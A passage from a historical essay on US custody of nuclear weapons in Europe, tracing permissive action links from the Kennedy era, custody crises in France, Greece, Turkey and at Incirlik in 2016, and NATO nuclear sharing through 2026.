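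If only the American headquarters in Europe has the code, nobody at the base, allied or American, can use the bomb. The general who commands the headquarters still can, so this would not have settled Pender's worry about commanders acting without the president. The president could make his own permission physically necessary only by keeping the code in Washington. It would then have to cross the Atlantic and go down the chain of command to the base, possibly during a nuclear attack.

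Deciding whether weapons should share a code raises a similar problem. A single shared code is easy to send, but anyone who learns it can unlock every weapon. Separate codes limit the damage if one leaks, but headquarters has to send the right code to each unit, and the units have more opportunities to make mistakes. Wiesner described this as a problem of communication and management that could be very simple or very complex.

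He also offered the military an exception. If circumstances demanded it, the government could release the number to the custodian in the field and return to the existing state of readiness. This made the locks easier to accept but weakened them against the third threat on his list, unauthorized use during high tension or combat. Commanders would most want the codes in a crisis, which is also when a president would have most reason to worry about who had them.

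Locks on American missiles later did little to restrain their crews, according to a disputed account by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety. He wrote that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles in the United States to eight zeros because it feared that the real codes would not arrive in time. He said that launch crews used a checklist to confirm this setting until 1977. If he was right, the crews could have unlocked the missiles without anyone else's permission. The air force told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros "to enable" a Minuteman, but that does not contradict Blair, since nobody ever fired one of the missiles in war.

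### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because almost anything that makes unauthorized use harder also adds a way for authorized use to fail. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. They gave priority to readiness and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given their purpose.

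At the September session, Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy why the military objected to the locks. He accepted that they were useful in some places, but he expected communications in a nuclear war to be "tenuous", and did not want American forces to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a message had not arrived. If the government installed the locks too hastily, he said, "We can be disarmed in effect".

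Wiesner had already answered much of this in his memorandum to Kennedy. He wrote that the locks were simple and, by general agreement, would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. He also argued that commanders could send the number by any channel that could carry a "go code", and that the United States already needed such a channel if it had any control over the weapons.

This reply is strong when the objection is that communications might be cut. A commander who may fire only on orders, and has received none, may not use his weapons whether or not they are locked. The lock matters if the order arrives without the code, or if the commander intends to fire without an order, either because he was given authority in advance or because he thinks he should. So the dispute over communications was partly about whether a commander who had lost touch with his superiors should be able to start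 using nuclear weapons.

The Defense Department also began checking how well the communications worked. The Joint Chiefs briefed McGeorge Bundy on 8 September, and Lemnitzer (1962) sent him the scripts in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*. The secretary of defense had ordered a study to trace the network from each nuclear site to the American headquarters in Europe. The headquarters also had to send unannounced, simulated release messages through the normal command channels and report the results and any needed fixes. The military expected the findings by 1 October. Such tests can reveal a slow relay or an untrained clerk, but not which headquarters would survive a nuclear attack.

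The locks arguably also helped readiness. The United States could put a locked weapon in places where an unlocked one would have been too dangerous, and a force spread over many bases is harder to destroy in one attack. Kennedy and Bundy continued the pause in new warheads for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. On this view, the Joint Chiefs were right that a lock makes an individual weapon slightly less ready, but the locks may have let the alliance keep more weapons ready in total.

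### An illustration of two orders and backup channels

The cost of requiring more than one message is easy to calculate. The figures here are invented and do not describe NATO's actual communications.

Suppose a release needs two orders, one through the NATO chain of command and one through the American chain, and each channel works 95 per cent of the time. Both orders then arrive about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If the code for the lock needs a third, equally reliable channel, the figure falls to about 86 per cent. If the code travels with the American order, as Wiesner suggested it could, the figure stays at about 90 per cent.

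If each of the two channels has a backup that also works 95 per cent of the time, a channel fails only when both its lines fail. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so each channel works 99.75 per cent of the time, and both work about 99.5 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which is unlikely in war. The main line and its backup may run through the same exchange, and one bomb may destroy the headquarters where both begin. If there is a further 5 per cent chance of an event that cuts every line at once, the probability of success falls from 99.5 to about 94.5 per cent, and adding backups that run through the same place cannot raise it above 95 per cent.

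Backups make real orders more likely to get through, but they also make false orders more likely to get through. Suppose each line has a 1 per cent chance of delivering a false order that the recipient accepts. Without backups, two false orders would get through about once in 10,000 cases. With a backup for each channel, each false order could arrive on either of two lines, and the figure rises to about four in 10,000.

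Military organizations estimate such probabilities. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that treats command and control as something to test and measure. One of the instruction's measures is the probability that crews will receive a valid order to use a nuclear weapon and then do everything necessary to carry it out. Because this probability depends on both receiving the order and carrying it out, planners cannot make it high just by building more reliable radios.

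### Locks on weapons in American hands

Congress had asked for the locks, but not on every American weapon. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the programme had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". The committee supported Kennedy's decision to develop and install locks, but objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships or otherwise completely in American hands, where it thought they would only cause delay. It also wanted some operational experience before the government committed to locking every type of weapon, and had written to Kennedy about this. By then the administration had asked Congress for $23.3 million, almost exactly the cost of Wiesner's fifth programme.

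Holifield wanted the locks used "specifically and in a discriminatory way", to protect against saboteurs, spies and seizure at bases where friendly foreign forces surrounded the weapons. Lemnitzer agreed, saying that a lock could not serve that purpose where foreigners could not get hold of a weapon.

Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department had told the committee that, for political reasons, the United States should treat American and allied forces alike in its nuclear plans. This was why Kennedy's ban on two-stage weapons covered American alert aircraft as well as allied ones. If only allied weapons had been locked, the allies would presumably have concluded that Washington distrusted them in particular.

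Several committee members had rejected this principle in a letter of 14 May 1962. Holifield argued that NATO countries were supposed to contribute and receive according to their abilities, and that the Atomic Energy Act required Congress to consider each agreement separately because conditions differed between countries. Lemnitzer, who had helped draft the NATO treaty, did not think uniformity had ever been one of its main principles, because he said NATO would then have fifteen strategic air forces.

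Wiesner's objectives provide a better reason than uniformity for locking American weapons. A deranged American can misuse a bomb as easily as a deranged ally, and the third objective covers "our own or allied military forces". Holifield based his argument on the danger from foreigners, which the law addressed and which he had seen on his tour, but the White House worried about other dangers too. If the president wanted to be certain that no general could start a nuclear war without him, he most needed locks on the weapons under American command.

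### Slow installation

Kennedy had made the Jupiters the first priority for the locks. At the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* on 1 May 1962, Atomic Energy Commission chairman Glenn Seaborg said he expected to start on them that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following autumn. Bombs for strike aircraft and two newer missiles, Sergeant and Pershing, would come next. But the United States began dismantling the Jupiters in April 1963, two months before Wiesner's completion date for the first programme, so the locks can have protected them only briefly, if at all.

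According to the briefing scripts that Lemnitzer sent to Bundy, two Sandia technicians joined a survey of NATO weapons, and within six weeks a new device was ready to demonstrate. On 11 August 1962 the Joint Chiefs submitted a schedule that would start in October. They called it a schedule for "possible installation", although the president had already decided to buy the locks.

The project apparently needed more support by the following March, when the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put it ahead of most other government work. In August the Defense Department postponed deciding whether to fit locks to its Minuteman missiles until it had considered a feasibility report, according to its *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

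The crash programme took longer than planned. Wiesner had estimated that the whole European programme would be finished in August 1964, but that July the deputy secretary of defense sent Bundy a modified plan with requirements for each weapon system in 1964, 1965 and 1966. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) also confirmed that the department and the Atomic Energy Commission would be responsible for the installation.

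In 1974, when a crisis between Greece and Turkey made it urgent to secure the nuclear weapons in both countries, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that some tactical nuclear weapons still had no permissive action links. Fitting the rest took about two more years. Many locked weapons still had the mechanical locks that Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap. By one count, just over half of American nuclear weapons relied on mechanical locks alone in 1981, and the last of these locks stayed in use until 1987. That count almost certainly leaves out part of the arsenal, because the navy did not finish fitting its weapons with permissive action links until 1996 or 1997.

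The delay had several probable causes. The United States had many types of weapon in Europe, and a lock designed for a missile warhead would not fit an artillery shell. The military had doubts about the whole idea. And once a weapon had some kind of lock, replacing it with a better one was easier to postpone.

### Later generations of locks

The early electromechanical locks accepted one code, which a technician entered using separate equipment. Later versions worked with a control in the cockpit, so in principle an aircraft could take off with a locked bomb and its crew could enter the code after the order came. If a base came under attack, commanders could launch the aircraft to save them without first giving anyone the ability to use the bombs.

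A mechanical combination could be long enough to split between two people, so that neither could open the lock alone. More advanced electronic locks accepted several codes, which let commanders unlock some weapons while leaving others locked. Some codes had other purposes, such as putting a weapon into a training mode or disabling it. Later locks also stopped accepting codes after too many wrong attempts.

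A code management system that came into full use in 2001 also made it easier for American personnel to change codes and to lock and unlock weapons. Changing codes matters because new people have to be given them over the years, and any of those people might reveal them. A person who learns an old code can't use it if the custodians have since changed it.

Even a perfect lock would leave other problems. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987), a history of the locks, covers accidents as well as terrorists, allies and battlefield commanders who act on their own. A coded lock is mainly useful against people and does little about a fire or crash that might set off the explosive in a bomb. To guard against that, designers need other safety devices and the kind of testing that Agnew supervised.

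A lock also stops restraining the people who hold a weapon once they have the code. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized any use, so that danger grows after a first limited strike, when controlling escalation matters most. The article argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. Locks with several codes help, because a president can release a few weapons and keep the rest locked. But a president who expects to lose contact with the front has to choose between sending more codes than are needed now and risking that the others will not arrive later.

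## Custody during political crises: France, Greece and Turkey

A custodian who distrusts the host country can remove the weapons before anyone takes them. The congressional inspectors of 1960 wanted American vehicles at the sites partly to make such a removal possible.

In May 1960 the Turkish army overthrew the government, little more than a year after American bombs and Honest John warheads arrived in the country. Joint Committee staff later told the State Department that the situation had been so unstable that General Norstad twice "almost ordered all the weapons to be evacuated". According to the National Security Archive, Norstad denied this after seeing a record of the conversation. He said that staff had routinely checked that the evacuation plans were up to date, and that he had not known about the check at the time.

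The committee's staff were repeating something they had heard, and Norstad had reasons to play it down. But even by his account, plans to evacuate the weapons existed by 1960. It is less clear how the Americans would have carried out those plans in a country whose army had just seized power.

### France leaves the integrated command

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told Washington that France would withdraw its forces from NATO's integrated command. The French forces left the command on 1 July, and de Gaulle gave allied troops until April 1967 to leave France.

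The American warheads assigned to French forces were kept with French air and missile units in West Germany, because de Gaulle had refused to let the United States store nuclear weapons on French soil unless France controlled them. Once those units no longer answered to SACEUR, the arrangement stopped making sense, because they were outside the NATO channel that a release depended on.

The Department of Defense custody history appears to record what happened next, although censors removed the country's name. In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed sending warheads "originally planned for" one force to American units in West Germany instead. The date and destination both fit France. If the force was French, planners had reassigned the warheads about six months after de Gaulle's announcement. The history's compilers worked from Pentagon files rather than memories, so the main doubt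 is about the censored name. The plan does not show when the custodians removed the warheads, and some may never have reached a French unit.

France was an easy case for the American custodians. They had months of notice and only had to move the warheads to other American units in West Germany, where the government wanted American forces to stay. French troops controlled the gates of their own bases, but their government had no obvious reason to keep the warheads, since it was asking the Americans to leave and had tested its own bomb in 1960.

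A French commander in West Germany could probably have overpowered the American custodians and taken the warheads within minutes. But France controlled only the site itself, and he would have been surrounded by a much larger American army. A Greek or Turkish commander who seized warheads would have been in his own country, with its forces to support him.

### Two hosts close to war

On 15 July 1974 the military junta in Athens used Greek officers in Cyprus to overthrow the island's president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded Cyprus on 20 July. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their territory.

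Officials had usually worried that an ally might start a war with the Soviet Union, but now one host might threaten another, or bomb a base where Americans were guarding nuclear weapons. On 19 July William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told a White House crisis group that Turkish action might include "preemptive strikes on Greek airfields". Coded locks and sentries offer no protection against an air raid. No one could count on Turkish forces to target carefully either, since they accidentally sank a couple of their own ships that week.

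When the Turkish troops landed, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger sent an order to the US European Command. An official history, the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, describes the order, but censors have blacked out what the command was supposed to do. The readable words refer to aircraft in Greece and Turkey "and from surface-to-air missiles in Greece". The "from" suggests that the Americans were to take warheads off the missiles and, presumably, bombs off the aircraft. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, told the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured", which could mean anything from posting more guards to flying the weapons out.

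The Department of Defense custody history describes a September 1975 paper on air-defence warheads in a country whose name is blacked out. The nuclear warheads had been taken off their missiles, replaced with conventional ones and put into storage, where they still needed American guards. This closely fits Schlesinger's order for Greece. If the country was Greece, the Americans pulled the warheads back from alert in 1974 but had not taken them home more than a year later. The history also mentions a removal of weapons on 18 July 1974, two days before Turkey invaded Cyprus, but the readable text does not name the country or link the removal to Cyprus.

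Taking a bomb off an aircraft and locking it in a bunker on the same base requires much less from the host than flying it abroad. The custodians do not need a transport aircraft, airspace clearance or a safe road. They still need the host's crews to let them do it, at a time when the host may expect to need every aircraft.

Just after describing the order, the U.S. Department of Defense history mentions reports that Turkey was not cooperating fully with "U.S. efforts", which may refer to securing the weapons or to trying to stop the war. If it refers to securing the weapons, the custodians depended on Turkish goodwill even to move them into storage.

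Meanwhile, Greece seized an American merchant ship that was towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo. The munitions were conventional, and a merchant crew is much easier to overpower than armed custodians. But the seizure showed that a host country expecting war might take whatever American equipment it could reach.

Schlesinger thought the Greek junta "unsophisticated, irresponsible" and increasingly desperate, and feared it would attack Turkey by land. On 21 July he and Kissinger argued over a proposal that censors have blacked out almost completely. The only surviving remark is that the Soviet Union would have to be told but would not object, because "they would regard this as quite a plum". That would be consistent with a proposal to withdraw nuclear weapons from Greece, Turkey or both. Schlesinger persuaded Kissinger, at least for a time.

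That afternoon Washington told Athens and Ankara that it would take a step, also redacted, unless they agreed to a ceasefire within twelve hours. Both reluctantly agreed, and the ceasefire began on 22 July. If the step was a nuclear withdrawal, the United States had used its custody of the weapons to pressure the hosts. But the step could have been something else, such as ending military aid.

Physical custody probably would not have held for long against either army. Even a bunker would only have delayed a seizure, because the Americans had no ground combat troops stationed in either country to defend it, and some of the weapons still had no coded locks.

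In Greece it was also hard to know who the host was. The junta's mobilization on 20 July had put officers who were not loyal to it in charge of combat units, and by 24 July the junta had fallen. American custodians could have found themselves dealing with a different Greek government overnight.

### Turkey in 1975

The ceasefire failed in August, when Turkey extended its occupation to about two-fifths of Cyprus. Greece then pulled its forces out of NATO's command structure, much as France had done, but stayed in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. American nuclear weapons remained in Greece until 2001, so an ally's departure from the command structure did not automatically lead the United States to withdraw its weapons.

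The next alarm was in Turkey. Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in February 1975 because of its invasion of Cyprus. In July, after the House of Representatives refused to relax the ban, Turkey suspended American operations at four intelligence sites and a radio navigation station. Incirlik air base stayed open, but only for NATO purposes.

On 9 August President Gerald Ford discussed the nuclear weapons with Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They were worried about security, for reasons that are still classified. Schlesinger wanted to avoid a "nasty incident" and described a plan to tell the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then "get them out".

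The plan required Turkey's permission to remove the weapons. The excuse would have let Turkey agree without admitting that the Americans distrusted it. It would not have helped if Turkey wanted to keep the weapons, and asking would have warned the Turks that the Americans were about to remove them.

Brown said that during the takeover of American facilities "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites. He also said that an American officer in charge of a site who could not communicate with the outside "has the discretion to start shooting". Brown wanted to limit that discretion to an obvious raid. Under the existing instructions, an officer who had lost communications might have started a gunfight with allied soldiers who had entered the site by mistake.

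The instructions let an isolated officer keep hold of the weapons without waiting for Washington, which addressed the gap inspectors had noticed in 1960. They also left him to judge whether he was facing a trespass or an attack. Brown's proposed change would have made a needless fight less likely, but it might also have let a host get further by moving in gradually instead of staging an obvious raid.

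The note of this meeting is much better evidence than the story about Norstad in 1960, because it records what the people responsible said at the time. The Turks made no move against the weapons, and Brown also said that they had so far behaved "very responsibly".

### Incirlik in July 2016

During the Cold War, Turkish pilots stood what they called the "nuclear watch" at four air bases. According to Worldcrunch, four pilots from each base's nuclear unit were ready around the clock to take off with American weapons.

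That arrangement had ended long before 2016. Incirlik was the only Turkish base thought to hold American nuclear bombs, and they were for American aircraft. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, who track nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 2023 that Turkey did not let the United States permanently base those aircraft at Incirlik. To use the bombs, the United States would have to fly aircraft in to collect them or first ship the bombs elsewhere.

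On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters' F-16s refuelled in the air from tankers based at Incirlik. The government closed the airspace around the base and cut off its outside power, so the Americans there relied on generators. American strikes against Islamic State from the base stopped for about a day, and outside power stayed off for about a week. The authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and accused him of taking part in the plot.

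The arrest was alarming because the officer commanded the Turkish forces guarding the outside of the base. If the accusation was true, he had joined a rebellion while American nuclear weapons were inside. Holifield had warned of a similar danger, a "Colonel's Revolt".

Andreasen, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture*, argued that terrorist attacks and political instability had cast doubt on assumptions about the security of American nuclear weapons in Europe. They wanted governments to assume that terrorists and thieves would target the weapons. In the foreword, Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, wrote that bringing the weapons home would "unquestionably" reduce the risks from terrorism and instability. Their argument covered Europe as a whole, and they did not claim that anyone had come close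 to seizing a bomb at Incirlik.

The reassuring argument is that neither side had much use for an American bomb that night. The plotters needed tanker aircraft, and the government cut the power and closed the airspace to ground them. The plot also collapsed within a day.

The bombs were also better protected than those of the 1960s. In 2015 workers had built a new security perimeter around 21 aircraft shelters at the base. A thief would have had to get past the American guards inside it, open an underground vault and defeat a coded lock.

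These are good reasons to think that nobody was close to setting off a nuclear explosion, but weaker reasons to think that nobody could have taken a bomb. The people worried about Incirlik were worried about both. Even without being able to set off a nuclear explosion, a government or rebel group could have bargained with a captured bomb or used the ordinary explosive inside to scatter radioactive material.

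The United States could not have counted on getting the bombs out that week. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the C-17A is the only transport aircraft authorized to move the US Air Force's nuclear weapons. It needs a runway, and Turkey had closed the airspace over the base's only one. A road convoy would have had to cross Turkish territory. Unless the United States was ready to use force, it needed permission from a government that was still working out which of its officers it could trust.

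How long the Americans could have kept custody of the bombs at Incirlik depended on who attacked. The base had well over a thousand Americans, compared with the 51 in the custodial unit at Volkel in 1961, and they could probably have held off a small rebel force until the coup failed. If the Turkish government had ordered its army to take the bombs, the garrison would have been cut off from reinforcements and dependent on stored fuel. It might have held out for hours or a few days, and a vault and a lock would have added time. Turkey could still have taken the bombs eventually, so their protection ultimately depended on Turkey's interest in staying an American ally.

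The closure, the power cut and the arrest are public knowledge. Less is known about the weapons, because the United States does not officially confirm where they are and the guards' orders are secret. In October 2019 the National Security Archive gave the number of bombs at Incirlik as 50. Kristensen and colleagues estimated 20 to 30 in 2023. The United States may have quietly removed some, or the estimate may have changed without any removals.

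Relations with Turkey worsened again in October 2019, when it sent troops into northern Syria. US State and Energy Department officials reviewed what to do about the bombs, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Proto Thema's *US reviewing options for pulling nuclear bombs out of Turkey*. The bombs apparently stayed. In July 2023 senior US Air Force officials responsible for nuclear matters visited Incirlik to discuss its "surety mission", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control.

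### Why the custodian hesitates to withdraw

Withdrawing the weapons is a custodian's most complete remedy, because a host cannot seize a bomb that has left the country. But the Americans did this readily only in 1966, when the host was leaving in an orderly way and the warheads were elsewhere. In the later crises, they needed the host's help more and had more to lose by withdrawing the weapons.

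Withdrawing nuclear weapons also does political damage, because it shows the host and other observers that the United States no longer trusts the host. On 30 April 1975, the day Saigon fell, President Ford ordered that no American forces or nuclear weapons leave overseas areas without his express approval. The Department of Defense custody history gives no reason for the order, but it notes elsewhere that one planned removal was on hold because of "political sensitivities".

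The freeze also applied to weapons the military did not want. At one site in the Pacific, commanders no longer needed the bombs, and keeping them there for long would have required about $1 million of construction to improve security. Later that year, SACEUR's staff warned that a unilateral cut in nuclear anti-aircraft warheads in Europe would look like a sign that American resolve was weakening.

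Washington could also have a reason to delay removing weapons from a place it considered unsafe, if it hoped to get something in return. The paper of September 1975 noted that many in Congress thought the storage sites in one country, whose name is redacted, were vulnerable to being overrun in a war or taken over in a coup. It also called the weapons' military usefulness questionable. Around the same time, the Pentagon was keeping some weapons that it could have brought home as possible "bargaining chips" in negotiations, probably over base rights. The United States was negotiating over bases with both Greece and Turkey in those years, though either passage could refer to another country.

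Planning a withdrawal in advance avoids some of these problems. In 1970 the United States required this for atomic demolition munitions, which are in effect nuclear mines. Troops who placed one ahead of the main defensive position had to be able to evacuate it quickly if political leaders did not decide in time to use it. That rule was meant for an advancing enemy, and an unreliable host is harder to plan for because its own troops may control the road out.

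Moniz and Nunn propose removing the weapons from Europe before a crisis. They would keep some of the aircraft, trained pilots and storage facilities there so that NATO's nuclear arrangements would not end entirely. They acknowledge that NATO is reluctant to do anything that might make it look divided over Russia. Another difficulty is that returning the weapons during a crisis would be conspicuous and might itself look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

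The United States may be preparing a less drastic option, which is to move the bombs elsewhere in Europe. Kristensen and colleagues reported in 2023 that work at RAF Lakenheath in England could allow it to receive nuclear weapons in a crisis, possibly from other European bases. This would not help if the host country had closed the runway at the base where the bombs were stored.

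## US nuclear bombs in Europe today

The United States now has about a hundred nuclear weapons in Europe, all of them B61-12 bombs carried by aircraft. At the peak in 1971 it had more than 7,000 there. In 1991 and 1992 it withdrew its ground-launched and naval weapons, which left 700 bombs. The number fell to 480 by 2000 and to 180 by about 2007, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). The surviving part of nuclear sharing, American bombs for allied fighter-bombers, is one of those that most alarmed the congressional inspectors of 1960.

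The United States does not publish the current number of its nuclear bombs in Europe. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, estimated that there were 100 to 120 in January 2026, at six or seven air bases in five or six countries. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimated about 100. Kristensen and Korda worked on both estimates, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

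Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*, broke the total down by base. Added up by country, their estimates are:

| Host | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s, with the first F-35As due in 2027 |
| Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados, with the first F-35As due in 2027 |
| Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As, since June 2024 |
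| Italy | 30–45 | Italian Tornados (10–15 bombs) and American F-16s (20–30 bombs) |
| Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, which would have to fly in |
| Britain | Unconfirmed | American aircraft |

On these figures, allied crews would carry only 40 to 60 of the bombs. American crews would carry the rest, which would never pass from an American custodian to an ally. Turkey and Greece also have aircraft that could join the nuclear mission, but only in reserve. The dual key, in which one government can withhold the bomb and another the aircraft, therefore applies to about half of the American bombs in Europe. For the other half, the host government can object to the use of its base but has no crew to withhold.

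### What survives from the Cold War

The same three layers of agreements still govern each host's role. The technical agreements between the armed forces are highly classified, but Kristensen and colleagues list some of their code names, such as Pine Cone for the Belgian agreement and Stone Ax for the Italian one.

The custodial unit also still exists, as a US Air Force munitions support squadron at each base where allied aircraft would carry the bombs. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Exercise And Base Upgrades* describes the squadron's job as securing and maintaining the weapons and, if they were to be used, transferring custody of them to the host country's air force. WordDisk's *List of United States Air Force munitions squadrons*, a copy of a wiki article and so not strong evidence, gives a squadron's usual strength as 125 to 150 people. Major Desreslers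 had 51 people at Volkel in 1961.

Host-nation troops still guard the bases around the American squadrons, so the custodians depend on the host for their outer defences. In 2008 a US Air Force review found that most of the European sites needed significant extra resources to meet American security standards. By 2022 NATO was finishing a thirteen-year, $384 million programme to improve security, communications and buildings at storage sites. In November 2024 it added an initial $500 million for the systems through which allies would consult and send nuclear orders. Germany expects to spend about €1.9 billion on its base, including preparations for the F-35A. Satellite pictures show the new fences and buildings, but not how well the guards would perform.

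Allied consent still depends on politics as well as physical control. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to remove the American bombs. Two of the three parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 had campaigned for removal, but the coalition agreed to keep the bombs. Germany's 2008 legal guidelines for its soldiers also forbade them to take part in using nuclear weapons, so a pilot who obeyed them would have had to refuse the mission for which the air force had trained him. The 2018 version reportedly dropped that ban.

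NATO said in February 2022 that a nuclear mission would need explicit political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. Every NATO member except France belongs to the group. Kristensen and colleagues found it unclear why a British prime minister would have to authorize the release of American bombs. They also doubted that all the allies could agree to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy had already used them against a member. NATO owns no nuclear weapons, so the group cannot launch any on its own. It is much less certain how far the group's refusal would restrain a president who wanted to use American aircraft.

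### No bombs on aircraft in peacetime

Allied aircraft no longer stand on alert with American bombs attached, which is the biggest change since the 1960s. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2021) reported that the bombs were in underground vaults and that the United States still held the codes for their permissive action links.

Each vault is in the floor of a protective aircraft shelter and has a lift to raise the bombs. It can hold up to four, but analysts think it normally holds one or two. In 1960, NATO had to choose between keeping a bomb in a separate store, hours from take-off, and loading it on an aircraft that an allied pilot could fly away. The vault eases that choice by keeping the bomb locked up a few metres below an aircraft that might carry it.

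Vault storage also changes what the custodian has to do. The young sentry whom Harold Agnew met had to act to stop an ally from taking off with a bomb, whereas today Americans have to open the vault and hand over the bomb before an ally can take off with it. A rogue pilot would find no nuclear weapon on his aircraft and would need the help of several other people to get one. The vault is less reassuring if the host's government or army wants the bombs, since the base is in the host's country, as it was at Incirlik in 2016.

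Crews practise the handover in an annual exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2026 exercise began in October, with Italy as host. Its purpose was to practise moving nuclear weapons safely from underground stores to aircraft, according to *Steadfast Noon 2026* (Σταύρου, 2026), an article on a Greek defence news site. *NATO presses ahead with 'Steadfast Noon' nuclear drill after Russia's nuclear warning* (Cook, 2026) reported that it could involve dozens of aircraft from 17 countries and that such exercises use no nuclear warheads or live munitions. Many of the countries have no nuclear role of their own and send conventional aircraft to support those that do.

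NATO would also need much longer to use the bombs than it once did. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NATO once measured the readiness of its nuclear aircraft in minutes and now measures it in months. The vaults cannot account for a delay that long, so most of it presumably comes from preparing crews and aircraft. The estimate is undated, and the new aircraft and larger exercises of recent years may have shortened the time.

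New loading areas for C-17A transport aircraft at several bases help the custodians move bombs in or out quickly, as long as the host country does not stop the aircraft from leaving.

### What governments decided in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US agency that builds nuclear weapons announced that the B61-12 was "fully forward deployed", which indicates that it had replaced the older bombs in Europe. The new bomb's guided tail makes it more accurate, so it can destroy a target with a smaller explosion and less fallout. Its yield ranges from 0.3 kilotons to 50 kilotons, which is roughly three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

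Britain decided in June 2025 to buy 12 F-35As that can carry nuclear weapons, base them at RAF Marham in Norfolk and join NATO's nuclear mission. The Royal Air Force has had no nuclear role since 1998, and all of Britain's own warheads are for submarines. Kristensen and Korda expect the new role to begin in the early 2030s. Kristensen and colleagues expect it in the mid-2030s because the base needs extensive work. The bombs would presumably be American B61-12s in American custody.

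That would put British crews in much the same position as the Thor crews of 1960. Unlike the cruise missiles of the 1980s, the F-35As will belong to Britain, and the United States could not use them without a British pilot.

There are signs that in 2025 the United States sent nuclear bombs to RAF Lakenheath, a British base that hosts American aircraft, for the first time since it withdrew its weapons by about 2007. The evidence is uncertain because the buildings needed for the nuclear mission were unfinished. If the bombs are there for American crews, Britain's say over them rests on the same promise of a joint decision that covered the cruise missiles.

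On 18 June 2026 the Nuclear Planning Group agreed to modernize NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning, according to Arab News' *NATO says it agrees to modernize nuclear capabilities* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026) notes that the group's statement was its first on nuclear deterrence since 2007. Neither account mentions a new host country or an increase in the number of bombs. Much of the modernization was already under way, so the statement may matter mainly because every ally except France publicly supported it.

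The day before, Finland's parliament had voted to lift the country's ban on nuclear weapons. The vote removed a legal obstacle to receiving them but was not a decision to do so.

### Talk of more hosts

On 1 June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was discussing whether to place nuclear-capable aircraft in more European countries. An unnamed source told the newspaper that an agreement was not imminent (Höller, 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*). Two days later Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were in talks about their part in nuclear deterrence (ABC News, 2026, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*). Polish leaders had already said they would be willing to host American weapons.

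In July the German news agency DPA obtained information that NATO planned to strengthen its nuclear forces in Europe. *Eiropas teritorijā apsver izvietot papildu kodolieročus* (2026), nra.lv's Latvian report on the story, described extra nuclear weapons as under consideration.

These proposals could mean hosting nuclear-capable aircraft without bombs, training a country's own pilots for a mission that would start from another country's base, or storing bombs permanently. Permanent storage is a larger step because it requires vaults, a custodial squadron and a stockpile agreement. In Poland or Lithuania, it would also contradict NATO's 1997 assurance to Russia that the alliance had "no intention, no plan, and no reason" to build nuclear storage sites in countries that joined later. Several analysts think Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 made that assurance obsolete.

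A Polish or Lithuanian base would be closer to Russian forces than any of the present ones. Custodians there might have less time to evacuate the bombs, and commanders would have a stronger reason to ready them early. This would renew NATO's old conflict between custody and readiness. China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026) warns that the trend will raise the risk of nuclear conflict.

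NATO's secretary general said in 2021 that the alliance had no plans to station nuclear weapons in any more countries, and its head of nuclear policy said much the same in 2023. Britain decided to rejoin less than two years after the second statement, so the lack of a decision about Poland is a poor guide to the next few years. In June 2026 the United States began a six-month review of its bases and forces in Europe, which could affect any plans for new hosts.

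In March 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for a different arrangement, which could allow French nuclear aircraft to deploy temporarily in other countries. The host would provide a base, but France would keep possession and custody of the weapons and the authority to use them, so no French officer would have to hand one to a foreign pilot.

### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

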